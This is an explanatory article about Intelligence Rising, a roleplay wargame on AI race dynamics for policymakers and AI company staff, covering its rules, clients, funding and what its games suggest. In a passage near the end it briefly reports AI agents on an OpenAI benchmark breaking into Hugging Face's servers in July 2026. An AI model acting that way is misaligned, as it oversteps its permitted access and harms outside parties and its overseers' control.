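# Intelligence Rising: an AI strategy game for policymakers and AI company staff

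## What is Intelligence Rising, and how is a session played?

Intelligence Rising is a roleplay about the future of artificial intelligence. Teams of players act as governments and technology companies, usually the United States, China and one large company from each country. They compete to build very advanced AI over roughly a decade of game time. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), developed it from 2017 with colleagues at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University. The UK charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs it.

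*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes two purposes for the game, which are to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks of advanced AI, meaning those that could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. The paper is the fullest public account of the rules, and three of its four authors helped design the game and run its sessions. The same three designers had described the educational aim more broadly in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), as training AI developers and policy professionals to prepare for future social and ethical challenges.

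Intelligence Rising is a wargame, an exercise in which people make decisions for competing sides in a scenario and deal with the consequences. Wargames can be non-military; companies use them to rehearse supply chain failures and cyberattacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class the game as a tabletop exercise designed mainly for teaching. A tabletop exercise is a wargame that players conduct by discussion over a few hours, around a table or online, whereas a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions achieve, whether by rules, dice, judgement or a mix. Some wargames have a separate group for this, but in Intelligence Rising the facilitator, who runs the session, also adjudicates.

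### How the game developed

In July 2017 Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and tried out an AI strategy roleplay with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who then worked there. According to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, the game "did not end well". Avin was also writing about methods for studying AI futures. That work concluded that good scenario roleplays were an important tool, and Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, traces Intelligence Rising directly to that conclusion.

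For the next two years the game had almost no rules. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Players chose their own roles, including heads of state, military officers, company executives and campaigners, and could attempt anything they had time for. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Avin and colleagues advised players to be realistic without being timid. About one action in ten, they suggested, should be something the player thought only 10% likely. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, a Chinese city about to be founded on Mars, and an artificial general intelligence. Observers' estimates of its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

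Games like this gave players a great deal of freedom, but the results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about the world, and the designers found it hard to see patterns across games. Most later changes gave up some of that freedom to make the games more consistent. A five-day design workshop at the Oxford institute in September 2019 produced the first structured tabletop version, with fixed teams and a fixed map of AI research. The 2020 paper describes an early form of it for eight players: a president and a defence chief for each of the two governments, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of the two companies. The designers drew on the free-form games when they chose to have only four teams. When they tried other actors, those that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it directly had few moves and rarely altered the outcome.

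A second workshop followed in February 2020. The team moved online because of the pandemic, and from April 2020 they tested a version that ran on Google Slides and the chat platform Discord. It introduced explicit conditions for winning and losing, and a simpler research map. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players consulting the same digital materials on laptops and phones.

The project also left the university that year. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay registered in November 2022 and took over operations. Its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) records that the game's nine original collaborators had since transferred their intellectual property to the charity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues date the transfer to 2024.

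The last large rule change on record is the "policy tree" of 2023, which draws on newer research into policies for governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention it but don't explain how it works, and they left games that used it out of their study, so a session in 2026 may differ in detail from the one below. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) still describes four teams as typical, but the companies are now ones like OpenAI or DeepSeek, and the facilitator can add Google or another firm when there are more players. CSER lists five formats: the online game, the tabletop game, an educational board game, and two free-form roleplays, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

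A 2026 documentary shares the game's name. It follows prominent figures from politics, military strategy and technology through a wargame that British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) credits to Marc Warner, the founder of an AI company. Cineuropa's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) names Nice Light as the production company. The charity granted Nice Light £150,000 towards a documentary in October 2023 and, under the same partnership, helped design and adjudicate a series of three special games. The wargame in the film is not the standard session and probably came from that series.

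### One turn, step by step

Players are assigned to the USA, China, Tencent or Alphabet (Google's parent company), according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the Intelligence Rising slides that introduce players to the rules. A game has four to six turns, each of which represents two years and takes about 30 minutes.

Each turn starts from the state of the world the facilitator has just described. Each team withdraws to work out a strategy, and then the teams negotiate. They may propose a treaty, offer to share research, ask for money or make threats.

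Next, each team commits to two policy actions. These can be anything the players can put into words, such as a new regulation, a naval blockade, or a campaign to hire a rival's researchers. The limit is meant to make attention scarce. A US team that uses both actions to try to win the next election has none left for even a good arms control proposal.

Each team also divides its "AI talent" among research projects. Talent is a number that represents researchers and, in later versions, data and computing power. The team must assign all of it every turn, to basic research, which opens up further research, or to products and capabilities, which bring more immediate rewards.

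Teams make these choices without knowing what the other teams have chosen. Each team must make at least one of its two policy actions public, but it may keep the other action and its research secret.

The facilitator then resolves all moves at once, handling secret ones in private, and narrates the results. Scores change, new technologies appear, and the next turn starts from the new situation.

### What the scores and the technology tree represent

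Every team has four scores. Teams use hard power for military action, soft power to persuade others, attract talent and pass laws, and cyber power to hack others or defend themselves. They use their budget to hire people or to build up the other three scores.

The technology tree maps the game's AI advances and shows which ones a team must reach before others become available. Since the online version, it has had two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. For example, the first level of the language lane includes "General Language Model", a piece of research that adds 1 to a team's talent; "Prompt Continuation", a product worth 1 point of budget; and "Automated Propaganda", a capability worth 1 point of soft power.

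The fourth and highest level leads to radically transformative AI (RTAI), whose effects on society would be comparable to those of farming or the industrial revolution. RTAI can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do as much.

Many applications carry "concerns", harmful side effects that the designers have written in advance. Players can spend actions on reducing them. If nobody does, global stability falls. This is a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10 and also falls when teams attack one another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they deliberately designed the game so that, unless the government teams regulate or plan ahead, companies will race on and produce concerns that governments then have to deal with. They also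 made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that players would take fast progress seriously and partly so that the politics of the final turns would still look familiar. Both choices affect how far the outcomes can be treated as evidence, because the rules are partly responsible for the world growing less stable as AI advances.

The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, or every four years of game time. The facilitator decides the result with a dice roll, adjusted for circumstances such as unrest over unemployment, the state of the economy or foreign interference. If the presidency changes party, the same players become the new administration.

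### Dice and judgement

According to the slides, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 is a success. In the 2020 version, a team got one die for each unit of talent it put into a research project. The slides don't specify how many successes a project needs, so the following figures assume, for illustration, that one is enough.

Suppose Alphabet puts three units of talent into a new language model. Each die fails on a roll of 1 to 4, with probability 2/3. All three fail with probability 8/27, so the project has about a 70% chance of success. One unit of talent would give 33%, two would give 56%, four 80% and six 91%. Each extra die helps less, which gives a team some reason to spread its talent across projects. But a team that needs one particular technology this turn, because a rival is close to it, does much better by concentrating. Splitting the three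 units across three projects would cut its chance of getting that technology from 70% to 33%. If the facilitator required two successes, the chance with three dice would be 7/27, or about 26%.

Dice settle only part of a game, and the facilitator judges what an action would require and how hard it should be. When a US government team tries to nationalise an AI company, for instance, facilitators have asked for extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. After teams sign an AI treaty, a facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it will comply or cheat, and cheating is harder if the teams put effort into verification. Facilitators can also introduce outside events, such as a breakthrough by a start-up that nobody is playing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators in their study handled some of these rulings differently,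 including those on nationalisation.

### How a game ends

A team wins if it develops AGI or CAIS safely, or if one of its four scores stays at least 3 points above every other team's for a full turn. For example, a China team with 7 points of cyber power wins if no other team has more than 4 and the gap lasts the full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if any team develops either technology without sufficient safety measures. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together, but players can negotiate a shared outcome, and some do.

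A final dice roll determines whether an RTAI system is safe. Safety research is part of the technology tree, and teams that have neglected it often rush to catch up near the end. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offers the deploying team the option to wait. If the team goes ahead, the facilitator judges how safe the system is likely to be before the roll. Teams that deploy in the same turn roll separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. Deploying in the same turn is therefore more dangerous than it may look to the players. If two teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system (again an invented figure), the chance that both were safe would be only 64%. The roll is usually still required even if every party has honoured a treaty.

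A debrief follows immediately. The facilitator reveals what was secret, and players assess how well they served the goals of their roles. They discuss what surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues considered recording these disagreements crucial because it lets players challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. They also used the debrief to tell players that the game's timeline was deliberately fast.

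### Group size, length and format

Most sessions have 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, private groups ranged from 4 to 20 people and conference games from 20 to 60. A session takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form. The turns take two to three hours, and introductions and the debrief take up much of the rest. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to make a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work". The charity has also tried a longer format, in which an academic partner's group played one game over three separate sessions and then discussed it in a seminar.

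The facilitators prefer to run the game in person. Online players were more easily distracted, by email for example, and came up with less creative actions, which the facilitators attributed to the loss of face-to-face argument within teams. The facilitators also found it harder to follow the whole story online, with several video calls and streams of private messages at once. They did not think these differences directly affected the storylines, and their study analyses online and in-person games together.

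## Why run it for decision-makers, and who has actually played?

A session of Intelligence Rising takes most of an afternoon and needs a trained facilitator for about ten players, so the game can reach only a few people directly. The organisers would like many of them to be decision-makers, people whose jobs give them a say in how companies build AI or governments regulate it. Technology Strategy Roleplay says its mission is to provide roleplays to "prioritised decision-makers in governments, technology firms, and other relevant groups".

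The charity's legal purpose, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document*, is to educate the general public, "particularly current and future decision makers". This is the clearest preference for an audience that the organisers have published. CSER lists students of AI governance as an audience alongside policy teams in governments and companies. Neither statement ranks officials above students.

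### Reasons to seek out decision-makers

The main argument for running the game for decision-makers is that few people have much influence over AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the most advanced models need so much computing power, and talented researchers are so keen to work with each other, that a handful of companies and the states that govern them hold far more power than anyone else. If that is right, a session that changes the mind of someone in one of those organisations could matter much more than one that changes an outsider's mind.

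The three facilitators in the study came away more convinced that engaging powerful actors is important. But they came to think that information and lobbying aren't enough to change how people develop and govern AI, because governments and developers respond to local incentives. This seems to us a real limit on what the game can do. A civil servant may leave a session convinced that governments should plan further ahead, then return to a department that rewards quick fixes. The facilitators thought it even more important to find out what influences powerful actors, which could make advisers, investors and insurers useful players too.

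A second argument is that the game lets decision-makers rehearse. The charity describes its workshops as simulations of high-stakes decisions, and practice is most valuable to people who may have to make such decisions for real. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear conflict during the Cold War. The researchers expect exercises like theirs to become more useful as AI progress speeds up, because officials will have to think clearly in unfamiliar situations.

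Players also get more out of the game when they understand AI and the role they are playing, as Avin and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper. The later study supports this, at least as an impression. Over the four years it covers, players arrived knowing more about AI risk, and the facilitators found that their games then focused on harder problems of racing and coordination.

Finally, facilitators are scarce. Three people ran all 43 games in the study, almost 200 hours of play. By April 2024 the charity had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training, and it listed the loss of trained facilitators among its risks. A facilitator who spends an afternoon with one group can't spend it with another, though the charity doesn't give this as a reason for choosing some players over others.

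### The case for students

Students are future decision-makers, and the charity's legal purpose explicitly covers them. Someone who played on a master's course in 2021 could easily be working at an AI company or in a ministry by now. The value of reaching students depends on how soon the important decisions come. The game covers about a decade, so a 22-year-old player would be in their early thirties by the end, perhaps old enough to advise a minister but probably too young to be one. If AI advances as quickly as it does in the game, many students will still be junior when the most important decisions are made.

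University students are much easier to reach, however. A course can put the game on its timetable, whereas a senior official has to find four or five free hours. All seven of the university course games in the study were also paid work.

Students and other volunteers can also help improve the game. On its old website, the designers asked for test players, preferably people who knew something about AI, international relations or roleplaying games. New facilitators need practice too, and an unclear ruling does less harm in a game with students than in one with a minister's advisers. In the charity's practice games in the UK and the EU, new facilitators tried out the game in several languages.

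Some players go on to spread the idea. *AGI development role playing game* is a set of instructions based on a session of Intelligence Rising with local groups in the Netherlands. It adapts the game for 8 to 20 players in four teams, with secret goals and weaknesses and five rounds that each cover three years. One to three of the group's members run the game, so it needs no facilitator from the charity, but the charity has no control over the quality.

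### Would officials play differently?

The designers' evidence doesn't settle whether experienced officials would make different decisions from students. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' backgrounds had a strong influence. Players with technical AI backgrounds often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. But this is the facilitators' general impression, and they don't compare senior players with junior ones, or officials with students.

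The gap affects how to read some of the designers' other findings. For example, players on government teams often struggled to think of inventive or effective regulation, which the designers take as a reason for governments to seek outside advice early. But their client list includes no government, so many of these players were probably not officials. People who draft regulation for a living might have had better ideas, or been more cautious because they know how hard it is to pass a new law.

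Experience in one role may not help much in another. A British civil servant who plays the Chinese government may be guessing almost as much as a student would. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, but the facilitators weren't sure that more confident performances were more accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

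None of this matters much for teaching, since students can learn from a game even if they play a president badly. It matters much more to anyone using the games to predict what governments will do.

### Who has played

The best record of past games is the appendix to the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which lists 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. We counted its entries to produce the following breakdown.

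| Type of client | Games | Of which paid |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 | 4 |
| Conferences | 5 | 1 |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **22** |

Courses, student groups and academic groups account for 22 games, just over half of the total, and for 14 of the 22 paid games. AI companies, which are much closer to the audience in the charity's mission statement, had four games, the last in May 2023.

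Clients heard about the game by word of mouth, mostly through networks of people already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. All five conferences belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who work on risks from AI. Twenty-one of the games were for clients in the UK and seven for clients in the United States. Eight were fully remote, and the rest were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore. The list includes no location in China, although two of the four teams in a standard game are Chinese.

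Many of the players had relevant jobs or were preparing for them. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players were working or training in these fields. That leaves at most four games without any such players. These figures don't account for how senior the players were.

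The study's list doesn't label any client as a government, but Technology Strategy Roleplay names government AI policy teams and technology foresight teams among its main types of client. It also reports running games with "government stakeholders" between November 2022 and April 2024. Both accounts can be true, because the study's list leaves out games that used the 2023 policy tree and covers only the three senior facilitators. The charity recorded 19 games in that period, whereas the study lists 14. Government sessions may be among the missing games, or officials may have joined sessions that a think tank or training course had booked.

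The total number of players is uncertain too. The charity estimated that about 150 people from 11 clients took part in the period to April 2024, assuming an average of 8 players in each of its 19 recorded games. *Science 2030*, an article by Brammer, Vora and colleagues about a game that Google DeepMind designed with the charity, gives a later total of more than 250 participants "from governments, tech firms, think tanks and beyond". This looks low for the whole history of the game. If the 38 private games in the study had 8 players each and the five conference games had only 20 each, the minimum for a conference, those games alone would have had about 400 players. The figure of 250 may count only sessions since the charity took over.

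### What the charity can afford

Technology Strategy Roleplay is small and depends on donations. In the period to April 2024 it received £222,940 in donations and £8,745 from its charitable activities, mainly fees from clients. Donors had earmarked £149,988 of the donations for the Nice Light documentary. One individual gave another £50,000.

The charity spent £192,548 in the same period, including £150,000 that it passed on to Nice Light. The remaining £42,500 or so comes to roughly £2,200 for each recorded game and £280 for each estimated player. These are our own rough figures, which spread all the charity's other costs, including administration and design, over the games and leave out the value of unpaid work. Fees covered about a fifth of the £42,500, so the charity was some way from its stated goal of supporting itself.

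Its income rose to about £306,500 and its spending to about £220,100 in the year to April 2025, the latest on the register, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. The entries for government contracts and government grants are "N/A" for both periods, so they don't show whether any government paid for a session.

### The high-stakes games and the film

The charity's most direct attempt to reach powerful people was the series of three "high-stakes games" linked to the documentary. It ran them with a partner it describes only as a leading AI consultancy and think tank, to bring together people from industry, government and civil society. Two had taken place by the time the trustees signed their report in June 2024, and the third was due that July.

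The film was meant for a wide audience, and the charity pledged up to £200,000 towards it. The trustees also expected a publication from the games by the end of 2024. They may have meant the film itself, *Intelligence Rising*, which had its world premiere at the CPH:DOX festival in Copenhagen in March 2026. The players in it include the historian Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States. There is no sign of a separate written report on the three games.

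These players were far more prominent than those in a typical session, but the film is poor evidence of how such people would behave in private. In her critical review, *"Intelligence Rising": Impending AI Doom at CPH:DOX*, Rubashevska (2026) points out that the players always knew they were on camera. She also found the group overwhelmingly Western and male.

On the film's fundraising page, the filmmakers now ask for donations to show the film directly to decision-makers and to run wargames in the United States and elsewhere. They write that they would sleep better if every government had played a version of the game, so in their view most have not.

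### Has the game reached governments since?

In March 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to an audience in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. As of December 2026, no session with the administration was publicly known.

Members of Congress have played a different game on a related subject. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they took part in a tabletop exercise about a conflict between China and Taiwan, where they had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted the exercise. So lawmakers can be persuaded to take part in an exercise like this, though an established think tank near Congress has obvious advantages over a small charity in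 London.

In June 2026, the charity ran a session with Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds research, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026). They presented Science 2030, the game about AI and science, and led the audience through an exercise in spotting future developments. This shows some official interest in the method, but it was a conference event about a different game.

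### Could the game encourage officials to race?

Some people who worry about AI risk are wary of running such games for governments, especially the military. They fear that officials would get excited about what advanced AI could do and decide their country must get it first.

The game gives them some grounds for concern. A team can win by developing the most advanced AI first, or by building a large enough lead in military or cyber power. The game's designers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, suggest that decision-makers consider Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and add that with stakes like these it is hard to rule out extreme measures. They also want senior advisers to treat the technologies behind AI progress as comparable in importance to national security. A defence official could accept all of this advice and conclude that AI should be developed faster.

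The designers intend the opposite lesson. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted the administration to realise that "there has to be some sort of coordination or cooperation" on developing AI. He presented this as a national security concern, and thought safety could sometimes remain a priority if governments defined national security broadly enough. The rules also discourage recklessness, since everyone loses if any team deploys an unsafe system. The facilitators became more worried about racing as they ran more games, particularly about the risk that it would lead to war.

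The facilitators have seen dozens of games, but most players see only one and can draw the wrong lesson from the last dice roll. Suppose a team neglects safety, races ahead and has a 60% chance of deploying a safe system (an invented figure). If the roll succeeds, the team wins, and its players may go home thinking that racing works. The facilitator can use the debrief to explain how close they came to disaster, but players who have just won are harder to convince.

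## What happens in the games, and does it say anything about the real world?

The 43-game study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is the main evidence on what happens in Intelligence Rising, and it depends heavily on what three facilitators remember. Avin helped run 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, hadn't facilitated any.

The project encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recording the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They completed it for 17 of the 43 games, and for about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report for the client. Saeri gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. Each then separately listed what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running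 the game had changed their own views. Finally, Saeri led a session in which the three grouped their answers.

The separate lists made it harder for one persuasive facilitator to set the agenda. But the three facilitators had been sharing lessons for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their reflections aren't independent. The study also gives few counts. It describes most patterns with phrases like "in most games" or "in quite a few games", so readers often can't tell whether something happened eight times or eighteen.

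### How a typical game goes

When research is public, the companies almost always start to race. They poach each other's researchers and put their talent into whatever will speed up later research. They spend a lot of time telling both governments how important AI safety is, but in their own research they tend to leave safety until RTAI is close, or try to get governments to pay for it. In most games the governments join the race indirectly, by funding or buying from companies in their own country. In a large minority of games they compete directly, often by nationalising a company or partnering with it.

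Government players mostly react to problems that have already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing RTAI. In the study's example, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by turn four.

Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could wipe out the AI lead in a single turn. The facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power. They suggest this is because teams can build up cyber power in secret, and players also seemed to feel freer to use it.

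The final turns are the most dangerous. Several teams often reach RTAI at once. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave everyone a reason to rush. In around a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which set Western companies back but usually didn't decide the game.

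Only a few games produced a treaty to slow down or share the development of RTAI, and at least one team with substantial AI resources usually cheated on it.

No team ever delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators almost always offered the choice and many players already knew about AI risk.

### Games that ended better

Better endings usually involved early cooperation between governments. Players recognised how large the problem was, built trust over several turns and agreed on treaties with strict verification. Some shared research findings or coordinated their safety work. Avin and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that cooperation was easier if it began early, or if players saw a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion.

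Pausing AI development before anyone reached RTAI also helped, and often prevented a catastrophe. Some players agreed to pause while RTAI was still some way off, but nobody who had a system ready to deploy held it back for safety reasons. If the same is true outside the game, an agreement that relies on companies stopping at the last moment is much weaker than one that takes effect earlier. The facilitators concede that the pauses in their games were perhaps less realistic than the races.

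In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. This often steered the game towards safer deployment but didn't guarantee a good ending. The facilitators couldn't rule out that some of these teams were just trying to gain soft power.

### How the facilitators changed their minds

The facilitators' growing fear of war made them more willing to accept China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states could keep their autonomy. In their games, states that were behind often attacked because they expected the winner to impose its values on everyone else. The facilitators now think that a guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical whenever a single RTAI system is likely to dominate. They also admit that such a guarantee would be very hard to enforce, since the winner could break its promise.

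This change depends partly on how players portrayed China. Teams playing the Chinese government tended to prioritise safety, at least as much as the American teams did. But most players came from Europe and North America, so this mainly shows how educated Westerners imagine a Chinese government would behave. A switch from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted safety efforts in the games, but this finding has a similar weakness. Players' portrayals of a new Republican president varied widely, and the facilitators took this as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome would be.

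### What comes from the rules and what comes from the players

The designers built some of these patterns into the game on purpose, including the tendency of companies to outpace governments. They list a relevant rule beside most of the patterns they report. The table below draws on that list and on the game's rules.

| Pattern | What the rules and rulings contribute | What players decide |
|---|---|---|
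| Companies race towards RTAI | Deploying it safely wins the game, and teams must assign all their talent every turn | Whether to share research, and how much to put into safety |
| Governments fall behind | Each government has two policy actions a turn, while new AI applications bring harmful side effects | Which problems to deal with, and how early |
| The side that is behind attacks | One team's win is usually another team's loss | Whether to attack, negotiate or accept second place |
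| Treaties break down | The facilitator may secretly ask each team whether it wants to cheat | Whether to cheat, and how much effort to put into verification |
| China nationalises companies more easily | Facilitators ask US teams for extra rolls | Whether to try |
| US policy swings after elections | Dice help decide an election every second turn | How to play the new president |

The nationalisation pattern is the weakest evidence about the real world, because facilitators made nationalisation harder in the United States and then observed that it was rarer there. They may well be right about American politics, but the games aren't independent evidence that they are.

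Other patterns depend more on the players. For instance, the people playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company often spent most of the game at the same table, though nobody had told them to act as one team.

Teams also had a real choice when they refused to delay RTAI, although the rules made refusing more attractive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team can deploy now with a 60% chance that its system is safe, or wait a turn and raise that chance to 80%. If it waits, a rival has a 50% chance of deploying first, with a system that is 60% likely to be safe. Waiting raises the chance of a safe outcome for the world from 60% to 70%, but it cuts the team's own chance of winning from 60% to 40%. Players will therefore deploy if they want to win and wait if they care only about safety.

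Players consistently chose to deploy, which suggests that knowing about AI risk isn't enough to overcome the incentive to do so. It's less clear whether real companies face the same incentive. A game ends after a few turns, so a team that waits may never get another chance, whereas a company that postpones a product by six months still has its staff and customers. Players also know that if they take a risk with the world, they can only lose a game. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

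### How much depends on the facilitator

The facilitators also influence the results during the game. For example, a facilitator who believes that cooperation makes AI safer will probably give better odds on the final safety roll to teams that cooperated. The finding that cooperation leads to better endings could therefore partly reflect what the facilitators already believed, and they could be growing more confident in it because of their own rulings.

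Professional wargamers know this problem well. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) discusses Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that the adjudicator is the "dominant player" rather than a neutral referee, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, proposes studying adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as players'.

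Epstein also used AI judges to measure how much rulings can vary. The judges ruled on 378 player actions from nine games, then ruled on them again with the same dice rolls. When the judges were free to set the difficulty of each action, 14 to 16% of the outcomes changed. When they started from a rulebook figure and could only adjust it, 3 to 6% changed. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than the AI judges. But Intelligence Rising leaves a lot to the facilitator's judgement, and nobody has published a similar test of its rulings.

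A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone would have given, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only 8. This suggests that differences in judging affect broad patterns across 43 games less than they affect individual endings, which can depend on one or two rulings.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators also served as designers and authors, and that the facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They would like other teams to develop and run their own AI roleplays so that everyone can compare results. That would be a much better test than more games with the same facilitators.

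### Was the fast timeline right after all?

The designers have a reasonable reply to criticism of the game's fast timeline. They never meant to persuade players that it was accurate, but by 2024 they had found, to their "chagrin", that it was closer to reality than they had expected. They also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress.

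This is a fair defence of the speed, but it is the designers' own judgement, and they don't compare the technology tree with real events item by item. They missed some important developments. Small start-ups produced many of the best systems, but they appear in the game only as outside shocks. The designers also didn't specifically anticipate ChatGPT, although the game included a boom in AI products.

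Some of the tree's more alarming entries, including automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and an autonomous cyber weapon, have become easier to believe since then. In July 2026, AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This only partly matches the tree's cyber weapon, because the agents weren't a weapon ordered by a government. Epstein used the incident as the scenario for the games in his experiment.

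But a good forecast of the technology would not show that the game gets the politics right. The facilitators note that computer chips have become as contested in reality as in their games, but they don't make a similar comparison for the treaties and last-minute attacks. These parts of the game matter most for their advice to governments, and they depend on how people behave, which the technology tree doesn't predict.

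### Can roleplay predict real decisions?

Researchers have separately studied whether people acting out a conflict can predict how it will end. Avin and colleagues drew on this work to explain why roleplay suits AI. They took three conditions from a 1996 chapter by Edward Parson: the outcome depends on the decisions of several parties, the available choices are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. They added two more from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: people expect large changes, and the decision-makers are in conflict.

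The future of AI plausibly meets all five conditions. But the conditions only help to decide when a roleplay is worth trying, and they don't show that its results will be correct. Some of the conflict in the game also comes from the rule that only one player can win.

The best evidence on the accuracy of roleplay comes from experiments by Kesten Green. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he disguised six real conflicts, including a nurses' strike and a dispute between American football players and team owners, and asked people to pick the most likely decision from a list. Some participants used only their own judgement. Others acted out the conflict in the roles of the parties, and their group's decision counted as the forecast. A third group were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. Roleplay forecasts were right 64% of the time, compared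 with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement.

Critics suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict, so Green added three of the types they seemed to prefer: a pay grievance, a corporate takeover and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over water. The game theorists did better on these, with 39% of their forecasts right, but roleplay was right 63% of the time. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) then combined these three with the five earlier conflicts in which the parties had interacted.

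| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |

Roleplay was more accurate than the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. Roleplay's accuracy still ranged from 29% for a protest by Dutch artists to 90% for the water dispute.

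Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, thought that biases in the first study's design had favoured the game theorists, so roleplay's real advantage was probably larger. But he isn't a neutral judge, because he had long argued for roleplay as a forecasting method and three of the conflicts came from his own research. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, later reported that groups of novices acting out nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. Only imagining the other side's point of view didn't work nearly as well, so the benefit seems to come from the interaction.

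One encouraging result for Intelligence Rising is that the successful roleplayers were students, who did well even when playing the governments of Iraq and Syria. Inexperienced players may therefore be less of a problem than they seem.

In other ways, Green's experiments differ a lot from the game. His players faced one decision with a short list of possible answers, and nobody had to rule on whether a cyberattack had worked. A game of Intelligence Rising is a long chain of open-ended decisions. Even if players matched reality 62% of the time at each of five independent turning points, they would get all five right in only about 9% of games. The errors wouldn't be independent, though, because each one changes every later decision.

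Advocates of using AI in wargames point out in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't share, and that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to control for. In Intelligence Rising, each team has to choose two policy actions every half hour. Real governments often do nothing, so this requirement may be one reason the games contain so many attacks.

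### What kind of research the game could support

A wargame can be useful to researchers without predicting anything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe four types of policy game, which they take from a 2020 dissertation by Elizabeth Bartels at the Pardee RAND Graduate School:

- System exploration games bring out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop.
- Alternative conditions games change the circumstances to see how decisions change.
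- Innovation games look for new policy options.
- Evaluation games judge players' decisions against a standard.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the four types by whether researchers want to understand a problem or address it, and by whether the research is at an early or mature stage.

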